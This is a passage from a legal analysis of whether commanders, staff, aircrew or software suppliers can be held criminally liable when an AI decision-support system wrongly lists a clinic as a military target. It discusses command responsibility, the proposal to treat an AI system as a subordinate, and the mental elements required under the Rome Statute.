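After proving the officer's crime, the prosecutor must still prove the other elements of command responsibility. The formal relationship is easy to show because the officer belongs to the commander's staff. Knowledge is harder to show because it must concern a subordinate's crime, and most evidence about the software does not. For example, a report that one target in ten is wrong is evidence of bad data, but it gives no indication that an officer is knowingly passing on a clinic as a target. The prosecutor would do better with evidence about people, such as earlier complaints about the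 officer or a practice of ignoring the no-strike list.

The Bemba case supports holding the commander liable for keeping quiet after the strike, even if he or she could not have known about the officer beforehand. The ICC's trial judges treated preventing crimes, repressing them and submitting them to the competent authorities as three distinct duties, and held that failing in any one of them can lead to liability.

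In version C, the commander approves the same list in the same 40 minutes as in version A, and the same clinic is destroyed. Yet under the orthodox view, whether command responsibility is available depends on a staff officer's state of mind, which is an uncomfortable result. Defenders of the view can answer that the doctrine was never meant to punish poor reading. It exists because commanders have power over people who may commit crimes, and version A includes no such person.

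### When every subordinate trusted the machine

Suppose nobody on the staff knew about the clinic. The analyst and the validation board saw a record labeled "barracks" with a high confidence score, and the aircrew saw coordinates and a description. They all acted in good faith, and each might have found the clinic with an hour's work.

Coco considers whether a commander could be liable for failing to control subordinates who trust a machine too much. He finds this more promising than treating the machine as a subordinate, since it at least involves people. But the subordinates must still have "committed crimes", and he doubts that they did if they lacked the required intent because they trusted the machine. On that analysis, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, even for subordinates he or she had encouraged to hurry.

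Coco's doubt is well founded at the ICC, but the result may differ elsewhere. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I treats recklessness as sufficient for the grave breach of attacking civilians, and the ICTY took a similar approach. Under that standard, an analyst who suspected that the record was out of date, realised that the building might be full of patients and let it through anyway could be guilty, and the commander could then be liable for failing to prevent the analyst's crime. At the ICC, which generally requires intent and knowledge, the same analyst would probably be innocent. National law could go further than the recklessness standard. If a country made it a crime for an operator to miss a machine's error through negligence, as Coco suggests lawmakers consider, commanders might have to answer for that crime too.

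Command responsibility fits version B particularly poorly. The doctrine requires a subordinate with a guilty state of mind and a superior who failed to act on signs of the subordinate's crime. In version B, the commander has the test report showing the one-in-ten error rate, but the analysts and aircrew may never have seen it. Ordering is therefore the more natural charge.

Spadaro accepts that a system's first malfunction may involve no crime by the operator, and therefore no liability for the superior. After that, both are "on notice" of the fault. If an operator later uses the faulty system with the state of mind that a war crime requires, a superior who did nothing to prevent it can be responsible. To avoid this, the superior may have to withdraw the system until it is fixed.

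How much this helps a prosecutor again depends on the court. Spadaro notes that ICC appeals judges have interpreted the statute's general mental element as requiring virtual certainty about future events. Suppose investigators trace the clinic strike to old records, and the unit uses the same database the following week. The analysts now know that some entries are unreliable, but any given entry is still more likely right than wrong. That knowledge is a good reason to stop using the system, but much weaker proof that an analyst who approves another entry is committing a war crime.

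The orthodox view may also give commanders a bad incentive. A commander who replaces analysts with software has fewer subordinates who could knowingly pass on a bad target, and so is less likely to be held responsible for their crimes. Spadaro would keep a human in enough control of the machine to be directly responsible for the harm it causes, which would also make that person's superiors answerable. This is a sensible policy for armed forces to adopt before a war, but it does not help a court judging a force that never gave anyone such control.

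### How the International Criminal Court has charged leaders over strikes

The ICC has issued several warrants over strike campaigns, but none of its public descriptions of them mentions an AI-generated plan. On 5 March 2024 its judges issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. The alleged crimes are directing attacks at civilian objects, causing excessive incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects, and committing inhumane acts as a crime against humanity. According to *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC* (Khan, 2024), the case concerns strikes on power plants and substations in Ukraine from October 2022 until at least March 2023.

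The ICC's *Jurisdiction in the general situation*, part of its web page on Ukraine, lists three forms of liability for each man. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that each committed the crimes jointly with or through others, ordered them, "and/or" failed to exercise proper control over the forces under his command. The Court uses almost identical wording for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, whose warrants it issued later in 2024.

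The "and/or" leaves prosecutors free to choose. A commander who approved an AI-generated plan could face the same combination of charges, and the difficulty over underlying crimes would affect only the charge of failing to control subordinates. Khan describes that charge as a failure to control "subordinates who carried out the crimes", which assumes guilty subordinates, as the orthodox view would require. But the Russian case is unlikely to resemble the eighty-target plan, because prosecutors allege a deliberate campaign under a state policy. Good faith might still become an issue for some of the crews, because someone who launches a long-range missile may know little more than the target's coordinates, and Khan acknowledges that some of the installations may have been military objectives.

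The warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, separate the forms of liability more sharply. In the ICC press release *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants* (21 November 2024), the judges describe both men as co-perpetrators of the war crime of starvation and of several crimes against humanity. For attacks on civilians in Gaza, the press release describes them only as "civilian superiors", without stating that they ordered the attacks.

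The judges found that the prosecution's material supported findings on only two incidents as attacks intentionally directed against civilians. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that Netanyahu and Gallant could have taken measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities, and failed to do so. This is consistent with the orthodox view, since the judges identified intentional attacks and did not rely on civilian deaths alone. But it is limited evidence, because the warrants are secret and, as Just Security pointed out, the press release does not identify the two incidents. Outsiders cannot tell which subordinates allegedly committed the crimes, what they knew or whether software recommended the targets. Netanyahu and Gallant are also civilians, so the prosecution must meet the stricter knowledge test for civilian superiors.

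A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, and none of these cases has reached trial. The Court's 2025 annual report to the United Nations listed all six men among suspects not yet arrested. In August 2026, Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* found no sign that prosecutors intended to seek confirmation of the charges against Netanyahu and Gallant, the step that precedes a trial. Neither man had appeared in The Hague by 21 November 2026, the second anniversary of the warrants, according to Israelinfo's *Почти невыездной премьер*.

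## The view that the AI system itself can count as a subordinate

In versions A and B of the eighty-target plan, nobody below the commander appears to have committed a crime, so command responsibility would not apply under the orthodox view. Some lawyers would make it apply by treating the AI system as the subordinate. The commander would then be responsible for failing to prevent the system's violations or deal with them afterwards, much as if a soldier had committed them.

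Human Rights Watch (2015) wrote that fully autonomous weapons would be "legally analogous to human soldiers in some ways" and might trigger command responsibility, though it still expected most commanders to escape liability. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the theory of command responsibility "will need to shift" as armed forces adopt such systems. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, go further and argue that the existing doctrine can cover a machine. They write about software that attacks computer networks by itself, but much of their reasoning would apply to any AI system under military command.

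### Commanding a machine

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that soldiers are subordinates because they work within a system of command and control, even though they make many decisions alone. This system consists of the structures, procedures and legal authority through which a commander directs and corrects operations. In their view, an autonomous weapon works within the same system, since the commander can give it tasks, restrict it to certain targets, areas or periods, monitor it, and replace or withdraw it. Commanders control soldiers by personal and institutional means and weapons by technical means, but Buchan and Tsagourias think most of the signs of control that ICC judges listed in the Bemba case apply to both.

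Supporters of this view accept that a commander can lose control of the system. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, operated on a network with no internet connection, so its operators could not reach it after releasing it. In such a case, a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander still had effective control. The argument is therefore weakest for the most independent machines, and the doctrine of command responsibility does not cover a weapon that pursues a goal entirely outside the commander's instructions.

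Spadaro replies that commanders replace, withdraw and restrict all their weapons, and that this doesn't make a weapon a subordinate. Other signs of control, such as the power to promote and discipline, make sense only for people. She relies on the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who argues that soldiers differ from weapons in kind, not degree, because only soldiers have legal obligations. An officer who receives delegated authority takes on a duty to use it lawfully, but nobody takes on that duty when a commander delegates the same decision to a machine.

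*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) offers a simpler way to describe the commander's position. The law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using weapons, and it does not require the weapons themselves to have intent. Lawyers can state that duty without treating the AI system as a subordinate.

Spadaro is more convincing about the law as it stands. Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces", which she reads as organised armed forces, groups and units. Buchan and Tsagourias themselves note that a weapon that departs from its instructions has only processed the information differently and has not refused an order, as a soldier might. That makes the weapon look more like an instrument, and a person who commits a crime with an instrument is directly liable.

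### A crime without a guilty mind

The orthodox view also requires an underlying crime, and Buchan and Tsagourias offer two arguments that a machine can commit one. The first is that a machine can have the required state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a result will normally follow. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon is aware of what it senses or recognises, and that it can be virtually certain of a result its programmers have written into the code.

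Counting the system as a subordinate would not help with target 47. The system's data label the clinic as a barracks, so any "knowledge" in the software is mistaken in the same way as the aircrew's.

Buchan and Tsagourias prefer their second answer, that "crime" here means only the prohibited act. Besides the arguments about excuses and early intervention, they point out that a commander can be liable even if nobody identifies the subordinates, and they reason that nobody can establish what was in the minds of unknown people. They add that courts have applied command responsibility to inchoate crimes, such as attempts, which the offender need not complete.

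Neither point is enough, because Buchan and Tsagourias need a finished act with no intent behind it. If soldiers from a known unit burn down a village house by house, a court can infer that they meant to do it without learning their names. Attempts are even less helpful, because a person who attempts a crime has the intent but has not finished the act.

### Training, stopping and disciplining software

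Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, apply the idea directly to decision-support systems, which they call "digital subordinates". They reason that such a system shapes decisions within the chain of command and so does more than a weapon does. They then translate a commander's three traditional duties toward soldiers into duties about software:

- Training becomes design and testing. The system must follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, and its developers must test it rigorously and correct errors and biases.
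- Intervening becomes monitoring the system in real time, with safeguards to override or halt it.
- Discipline falls on the people behind the system, and investigators use its records to trace how it reached a decision.

Scharf and Bazzy also compare a system's output with a soldier's assurances. Commanders have a duty to seek reasonably available information, so they may not rely on either blindly.

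Much of this is sensible military practice, and Spadaro also wants commanders to understand their systems and to withdraw faulty ones. She bases these duties on the commander's supervision of human operators and on the general duty to spare civilians. She rejects the comparison with training because teaching soldiers the law assumes that they have common sense and basic morality.

The duty to punish is harder to apply to a machine. The doctrine requires commanders to punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, but no commander can punish a machine and no court can try one. Spadaro concludes that a commander can never have effective control over a machine in the legal sense, because effective control means the material ability to carry out these duties.

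Buchan and Tsagourias base their answer on the word "repress" in Article 28. The trial judges in the Bemba case defined it with terms such as "subdue" and "restrain". A commander can restrain a system by correcting a defect, returning it to its programmers or taking it out of service.

Spadaro's conclusion may go too far. The Bemba judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them *or* refer them, and a commander who can switch off a system can at least prevent its next violation. The Rome Statute also requires only measures within the commander's power. But correcting a faulty system is no more a response to a crime than repairing a jammed gun is. A commander could never carry out one of the doctrine's central duties toward a machine, which is good evidence that the drafters had only people in mind.

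Scharf and Bazzy's solution is to discipline the AI system's human counterpart, which returns to the orthodox view. If that person committed a crime, the commander already has a human subordinate, and the commander's liability does not depend on counting the AI system as one. Otherwise, there is still nobody to punish.

Treating repair as a form of repression would also affect new commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias think a new commander who learns of a system's past violations must have it reprogrammed or withdrawn, or be guilty of neglect. International courts have refused to hold commanders liable for failing to punish crimes that soldiers committed before the commander took over. The case for a duty is stronger with software, because an unrepaired fault is likely to cause the same violation again. But that risk is a reason for prevention and has little to do with punishment.

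### Developers and procurement officers as commanders

If the system counts as a subordinate, it may have several superiors. Scharf and Bazzy would treat developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, each with authority over a different layer of the system. They write that in modern conflict "responsibility must follow influence". A developer who trains a model on biased images, for example, may affect who gets attacked as much as an officer in the field does.

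Buchan and Tsagourias reject this. They point out that international courts have consistently refused to treat influence, however strong, as effective control. They exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use as superiors, because none of them commands the weapon in operation. They allow a narrow exception for a programmer who makes the final decisions about how the weapon operates while a commander decides when and where to use it. Both pairs of authors treat the machine as a subordinate, but they disagree about who its superiors are.

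A wider definition of "commander" is also hard to reconcile with Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy, and resolves ambiguity in favour of the accused. Scharf and Bazzy themselves describe AI systems as "analogous to subordinates". A prosecutor could answer that Article 22 applies to the definitions of crimes, whereas Article 28 concerns who is liable for them. Buchan and Tsagourias could not easily give that answer, because they regard command responsibility as liability for the commander's own neglect of duty, which would make Article 28 the definition of an offence.

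Most developers would also benefit from the Rome Statute's more lenient knowledge test for civilian superiors, which Scharf and Bazzy do not discuss. They want to apply the "should have known" test, but the Statute limits that test to military commanders and people who effectively act as such. An engineer at a private company would probably count as a civilian, if a superior at all.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the doctrine because they doubt that states would agree on a new treaty, and because negotiations might weaken existing treaties. They oppose strict liability, and note that the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia refused to convict people of crimes that were merely a foreseeable result of a group's plan, because customary law had not recognised that form of liability when the crimes took place. A defence lawyer could likewise object that customary law did not recognise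 digital subordinates at the time of the alleged crime.

### Margulies, Kraska and the accessory route

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed in 2017 to reconfigure command responsibility for autonomous weapons. According to Spadaro, his proposal would change the doctrine to accommodate some forms of machine criminality, whereas Buchan and Tsagourias's argument is a creative reading of the existing doctrine. She also cites Margulies for the point that commanders should understand a system well enough to tell whether they can use it lawfully in the circumstances.

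States could make such a change by amending the Rome Statute, concluding a new treaty, or altering their military manuals and penal codes until customary law changed too. This would avoid most of the difficulty with Article 22, but only for strikes after the change.

James Kraska, another American scholar, prefers a broader concept that he calls command accountability. According to Spadaro, it includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility, and it is meant to reflect how armed forces work. It does not depend on treating a machine as a subordinate. In version B, superiors could remove the commander from command for releasing 80 strikes after spending 30 seconds on each, without proving that anyone had committed a war crime. Removal may be the most likely consequence in practice, but it does not settle whether the commander is criminally responsible.

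Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal also avoids the language of command. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group that carried out the crimes. By analogy, Scharf and Bazzy would treat the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and hold liable anyone who deploys it despite known or reasonably foreseeable risks.

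Katanga is a poor model for version B because he helped people who had a criminal purpose. The analysts and aircrew in the example wanted to hit military targets, and a report that one target in ten is wrong does not show that anyone planned to attack civilians. Scharf and Bazzy also argue that the Rome Statute leaves room for recklessness, but Buchan and Tsagourias cite an ICC trial judgment to argue that it does not.

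### Software that only recommends

Buchan and Tsagourias turned to command responsibility because a commander may not have intended or foreseen a particular attack by an autonomous weapon that selects targets as conditions change. They accept that ordinary liability may be enough when a commander uses an autonomous weapon against planned, stable targets. Decision-support systems do not raise the same problem. The commander in the eighty-target plan has a list that includes target 47 before any aircraft takes off, and the bombing happens because the commander approves the plan.

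It is also hard to say what prohibited act the software performed. The war crime is directing an attack against a protected building, but a decision-support system only puts the building on a list. Command responsibility covers subordinates who assist a crime, so a prosecutor might argue that the software assisted. But assistance requires someone else's crime, and the aircrew did not commit one if they honestly believed the list.

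If a court did accept that a prohibited act is enough, it would not need to treat the software as a subordinate, because the aircrew who bombed a clinic committed a prohibited act and are the commander's human subordinates. If the court required a guilty mind, treating the software as a subordinate would not help, because the software does not have one. When software only recommends, the result depends on what counts as a crime, and calling the system a subordinate adds little.

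A comparison with human staff work supports the same conclusion. If a staff officer proposes an unlawful target and a general approves it, the general would naturally be charged with ordering the attack rather than with failing to stop the officer from proposing it. Scharf and Bazzy come close to conceding this when they describe decision-support systems as "extensions of the commander's authority", a phrase that fits an instrument better than a subordinate.

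### Version B under the proposal

If a court nevertheless accepted the whole proposal, including the idea that listing a clinic can be the underlying crime, the elements of command responsibility would change as follows in version B.

| Element | Existing law | AI system as subordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relationship | Commander and human subordinates | Commander and the system as well |
| Underlying crime | None, since the staff and aircrew trusted the list | The listing of the clinic, without any guilty mind |
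| Knowledge | Must concern crimes by people, about which the report says little | Can come from the report, which warns of the system's errors |
| Failure | No failure to prevent or punish a crime, since there was none | Releasing the plan without checking it or restricting the system |
| Likely result | Not guilty under command responsibility | Probably guilty |

The proposal's biggest effect would be on how the test report counts against the commander. On a charge of ordering, a one-in-ten doubt about target 47 is probably too small to establish liability. Under the proposal, the report would not have to contain anything specific to target 47. Buchan and Tsagourias think technical reports of defective software can be enough to show that a commander should have known of coming violations, because the information need not be specific.

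Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) objects that the "should have known" test assumes technical understanding that commanders often lack. The objection is weaker in version B, because a commander can understand an error rate of one in ten without understanding machine learning.

The commander would still have a defence, because Buchan and Tsagourias would acquit someone who assessed the available information reasonably but reached the wrong conclusion. The commander might show, for example, that staff had checked every entry against the no-strike list after the test, or that the errors in the report concerned only the locations of empty vehicles. The defence would probably fail if the commander had read the report and simply carried on.

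The proposal would therefore replace a probable acquittal with a probable conviction by punishing carelessness about a faulty system. On Buchan and Tsagourias's reading, the commander would be convicted of neglecting a duty rather than of attacking a clinic. That description of what the commander did is easier to defend, but the charge is close to an offence of failing to take precautions, which states have not created.

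### No court or state has adopted it

As of December 2026, no court appears to have treated an AI system as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility, and no state appears to have adopted the idea. Scharf and Bazzy ask courts to adapt the doctrine but cite none that has done so.

States' statements mostly weigh against treating an AI system as a subordinate. In 2019 a group of government experts on autonomous weapons affirmed principles that warn against treating these systems as if they were human. The American law of war manual specifies that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not weapons. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compared American, British and NATO policies in 2026 and found that they variously require human judgement, oversight or responsibility. It also found that published Australian doctrine had not yet set a standard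 for commanders who approve AI recommendations.

A bill before the U.S. Congress would make a commander answerable without treating the machine as a subordinate. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action. For each engagement or class of engagements, the Pentagon would have to identify a commander who is accountable under military and international law, however much the AI contributed. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, who might not be the person who approved the plan. Even if Congress passed the bill, an international prosecutor would have to prove every element of a crime to convict that officer.

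## The view that trusting the machine can leave no one guilty

A prosecutor has to prove what the accused knew and intended as well as what they did. A commander who trusted the software may not have had the state of mind that a war crime requires. If the analysts and the aircrew trusted it too, bombs can destroy a clinic and kill its patients without anyone having committed a crime.

Coco starts from an accident on 22 March 2003, when an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. The operators had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the system, but they trusted it and shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members. Coco asks whether they would have been criminally responsible if the aircraft had been civilian. On his reading of the Rome Statute, their mistake would probably have protected them.

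### From a false belief to an acquittal

Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. The prosecutor must prove that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians taking no direct part in the fighting, and that the accused intended them to be its object. The offences of attacking medical units and civilian objects also require intent, so the argument is the same whether the charge concerns the clinic or the people inside it.

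Under Article 30, a crime generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he or she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The accused must also be aware of the relevant circumstances. A commander who thinks target 47 is a barracks, when it is in fact a clinic, lacks that awareness.

Article 32, on mistake of fact, confirms the result. The Elements of Crimes, which breaks each offence in the Statute into parts, treats Articles 30 and 32 as working together. Under the heading *Article 8 War crimes*, a footnote on awareness of a victim's protected status refers to "the interplay between articles 30 and 32".

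Coco explains that the test for mistake is subjective, so even a very careless belief can lead to an acquittal if the commander honestly held it. But a court may treat an absurd belief as a sign of dishonesty. The mistake must also be about something that matters to the crime, so a commander who means to bomb one group of civilians and hits another has no defence.

A commander who approved the list without reviewing it may never have formed any belief about target 47. The prosecutor has to prove that the commander knew the building was a clinic, and a commander who never thought about the building did not know that.

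In version A, the argument leads directly to an acquittal. In version B, the commander cannot credibly claim to have believed that all 80 entries were right, but can still claim to have believed that each one was, since each had a nine-in-ten chance of being right.

A dispute about intent partly determines whether the near-certainty of some error on the list is enough. Héctor Olásolo, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks it is enough that the attacker accepts harm to civilians as a necessary consequence of pursuing another goal. Ambos thinks the attack must be aimed at harming civilians, which would make the commander in version B clearly innocent. Olásolo's view gives the prosecutor an argument, but only if the court treats the 80 strikes as a single attack. For target 47 alone, harm to civilians was unlikely, so it was not a necessary consequence.

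### Harm that nobody weighed

Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers attacks that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. This charge presupposes a real military objective, so it does not fit target 47. Suppose instead that target 52 is an ammunition store beside a block of flats.

If the system's collateral damage estimate missed the flats, the commander did not know about the harm, and the earlier argument applies. The case is harder if the estimate was right and appeared on the target card, but the commander never considered it.

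For most crimes, not having thought about the matter would be no defence. For terms such as "inhumane" and "severe", the general rule in the Elements of Crimes (International Criminal Court, 2000) is that the accused need not have "personally completed a particular value judgement, unless otherwise indicated". A guard who beats a prisoner cannot escape conviction by saying that he never asked himself whether the pain was severe.

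Footnote 37 of the Elements makes an exception for excessive harm by requiring the attacker to have actually judged that the harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Coco concludes that someone who relied too heavily on a machine probably made no such judgement.

Taken literally, the footnote benefits commanders who don't consider the harm. A commander who weighs the expected deaths, sees that they are clearly excessive and attacks anyway is guilty, but one who approves the strike without considering them is not. A prosecutor could reply that approving a strike is itself a judgement about the harm, because the targeting procedure assigns that judgement to the commander. But approval implies that the commander judged the harm acceptable, and a conviction requires that the commander knew it was clearly excessive.

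The figures on the card could still defeat the defence. In *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, Corn (2024), a former US Army lawyer, gives the example of an enemy field kitchen inside a school full of children. The kitchen is a lawful target. If the commander knew about the children and knew that the attack would probably kill or wound dozens of them, the imbalance would justify finding that he or she knew the harm was excessive. If the card for target 52 showed an equally stark imbalance, and the prosecutor could prove that the commander had read it, a court might not believe that the commander made no judgement, since thirty seconds is long enough to read two numbers.

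Neither version of the example contains evidence of that kind. The test report in version B gives the rate at which targets are wrong, but it doesn't show how often the system underestimates harm to civilians around a genuine target.

### Inferring intent from the results

Few commanders admit to attacking civilians on purpose, so courts may infer intent and knowledge from the circumstances. The result of an attack, such as a destroyed clinic, is part of the evidence, but Corn argues that it is rarely conclusive. The crimes concern the decision to attack, so a commander who deliberately aims at civilians is guilty even if the bomb misses. An honest mistake can also kill many civilians. Results can justify an investigation and charges, but they justify a conviction only if no reasonable explanation other than guilt remains.

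Corn uses an example from the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. Prosecutors relied on Gotovina's order to attack the city of Knin with artillery, which looked like an order to shell the whole city. His artillery commander explained that they had already identified military targets inside Knin and that he understood the order to refer to those targets.

A commander who approved an AI-generated plan has a similar explanation on file, a card listing target 47 as "barracks". In version A, that record probably rules out inferring intent, however bad the staff work behind it was. In version B, it is still a reasonable explanation, because most of the list was probably correct.

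ICC trial judges have been somewhat flexible about intent. Coco notes that in the cases of Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader, they accepted the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent to attack civilians. The accused must at least have known that civilians were in the targeted area. A prosecutor in version B could argue that releasing a list with a one-in-ten error rate is indiscriminate. But Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, finds no agreement among states on how many errors are tolerable even in an autonomous weapon, and asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make one inherently indiscriminate.

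The commander's other conduct may reveal more about his or her state of mind. Corn thinks courts should examine what precautions the commander took across all operations, whether suspicious attacks formed a pattern, and how the commander responded to reports of violations. If the commander in version B had approved similar lists for weeks, learned that several clinics had been hit and never ordered an inquiry, a court could conclude that he or she did not care whether the targets were lawful, which is closer to recklessness than to intent.

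### Wilful blindness

Some legal systems treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. Under the definition Coco quotes, the accused must have realised that the fact was highly probable but held back from final confirmation so as to be able to deny knowing it. Tim McFarland, who has written a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, proposes reading Article 30 to include this state of mind. The article would then cover an operator who ignored information that cast doubt on a machine's output.

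Coco found no ICC case that had adopted the proposal. He also doubts that it would be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, because it supplies only knowledge, and the prosecutor must also prove that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack. For target 47, this objection may be too cautious, because a person who knows that a building is only a clinic and orders its destruction can hardly deny meaning to attack a clinic. It is harder to say whether a court would infer that intent from knowledge the commander never actually had.

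The doctrine makes no difference in version A, where the commander suspected nothing. In version B, if the commander left the test report unopened because he or she guessed that the results were bad, a court could treat the commander as knowing its contents. But the report gives an error rate of one in ten, which is far from a high probability that target 47 is a clinic.

A finding of wilful blindness would require worse facts. Suppose the system marked target 47 as a probable medical site, and the commander had told staff to remove such warnings before the list reached the command post. The commander would then have avoided a warning about a specific building. Ordinary haste is different, because a commander who skips a check to save time is not trying to preserve an excuse.

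### Recklessness

The most promising way to convict the commander in version B is to apply a lower mental element. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I accepts recklessness for the grave breach of attacking civilians but excludes ordinary negligence, in which a person acts without thinking about the consequences.

The ICTY judges followed this approach in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, and again in the 2008 appeal of Pavle Strugar, the commander in the Dubrovnik case. Both rulings concern the state of mind required for the crime of attacking civilians. In the Blaškić appeal, the judges refused to convict a commander of ordering crimes merely because he knew of a risk and accepted it. That ruling is compatible with the other two because it concerns the additional state of mind required to hold someone liable for ordering a crime.

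The outcome in version B could therefore depend on the charge. If the prosecutor charges ordering, the substantial-likelihood test applies, and a one-in-ten doubt is probably too small to meet it. If the court accepts that the commander personally committed the crime, using the software or the aircrew as an instrument, recklessness could be enough. Coco reaches that result for a general who deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters. The case against the commander in version B is a little weaker than the case against that general, because the report does not show whether the wrong entries were clinics or empty fields.

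This route appears to be unavailable at the ICC. When judges confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009, they read Article 30 as requiring something close to certainty. They excluded cases in which a person foresees a crime as a possibility and goes ahead anyway. Article 30 allows exceptions where the law provides otherwise, but the offence of attacking civilians contains the word "intentionally", which leaves a prosecutor little room to argue for one. The ICTY has closed, so the lower standard now matters mainly to national courts and to any future tribunal that adopts it.

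Even if recklessness were enough for guilt, the commander in version A would not be convicted. Coco points out that someone who trusts a machine too much may fail to notice the risk as well as the error, and a person who sees no risk cannot accept it. The commander in version B might try a similar defence, because people can overtrust a system even after learning that it makes mistakes. A court should be sceptical of this defence if the commander had read the report that morning, because failing to think about a known risk while signing is a weak excuse for taking it.

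National law could cover more cases. Under English law, a person is negligent if they take an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have avoided, whether or not they noticed the risk. For negligence, the American Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care. Corn notes that a grossly negligent decision to attack can satisfy the mental element of manslaughter in American military law, though the prosecutor must also prove that somebody died. If the clinic was empty, dereliction of duty might be the better charge.

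Under laws of this kind, even the commander in version A might be convicted. A court martial would have to decide whether a reasonable commander would have spent more than 30 seconds on each target, or could have relied on the staff to check them. But the conviction would be for manslaughter or dereliction, not for the war crime of attacking a clinic.

### Whether AI creates a special gap

Heller (2023), a scholar of international criminal law, thinks critics overstate this problem. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes that nobody can prosecute. In his example, a soldier commits no war crime if he attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes is an enemy tank. The same is true if he fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians, provided he had no reason to suspect a fault.

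Heller defends autonomous weapons, but his reasoning also applies to decision-support systems. In his view, an accountability gap created by machines should worry us only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks machines will misidentify targets less often.

Bo rejects the comparison in her 2025 reply. She argues that it is increasingly hard to separate human errors from machine errors, because people choose the training data, label it and decide what counts as suspicious behaviour, and the software then influences what other people decide. For example, years ago a person may have entered the record that lists target 47 as a barracks. The system used that record, and the commander trusted the result.

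Bo also questions whether machines are more accurate than humans. Developers measure accuracy on a sample of data, and a system may perform differently in a new war. Armed forces publish too little about human targeting errors for a proper comparison. Deciding whether someone is a lawful target also requires judgement about the context, as well as the ability to recognise objects.

Bo objects more fundamentally to treating the existing gap as inevitable. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility disappears in ordinary targeting. The analyst feels pressure from the commander to give an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander relies on the analyst's information, and each can blame the other for the result. Bo suspects that armed forces often use the word "mistake" to hide systemic failures.

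Heller is right about the law. Article 32 applies the same way whether the false information came from a spy, a satellite or a computer program, and a rule that punished only mistakes made with software would be hard to justify. His argument is less convincing if it is meant to show that AI leaves the overall problem unchanged, because a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. Suppose human staff produce 10 targets a day and get one in ten wrong, while a system produces 80 and gets one in twenty wrong. The system has half the error rate but makes four mistakes a day instead of one, and all four go unpunished if everyone acts in good faith.

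The source of the mistake can also affect what an investigation finds. If a human analyst mislabeled a clinic, investigators can question the analyst and may discover that somebody knew the truth, as in version C. If software made the error, they may find only people who passed it on.

Bo warns that a commander who had no real opportunity to catch an error could become a scapegoat. She cites research on aviation, where responsibility stayed focused on pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She expects the law on unlawful attacks to move away from direct intent and towards failures of supervision and foreseeable risk. That would help a prosecutor in version B, but it is a forecast, and the Rome Statute's ban on extending crimes by analogy limits how far ICC judges could go without new rules. Heller seems unpersuaded, judging by the title of his closing reply to his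 critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

Bo knew of no prosecution for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting systems. The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant could give the ICC its first opportunity to examine such a case, according to Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024), which stresses that this depends on many "ifs". The charge is intentionally attacking civilians, so the judges would have to decide what the people who used the software knew and intended.

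### Suppliers as accomplices

If the commander is innocent, a prosecutor might turn to the company that supplied the software. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime, including by providing the means to commit it. Hassan and Osman, in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, consider it highly likely that people who provide the means for crimes by autonomous weapons are responsible under this rule.

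Coco identifies two obstacles to liability for assisting a crime. The first is that the person assisting must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a company that sells targeting software normally wants the software to find military targets. Customary law may be less demanding, since the ICTY required only that the person assisting knew about the crime. The second, more serious obstacle is that there must be a crime to assist, and in versions A and B there may be none.

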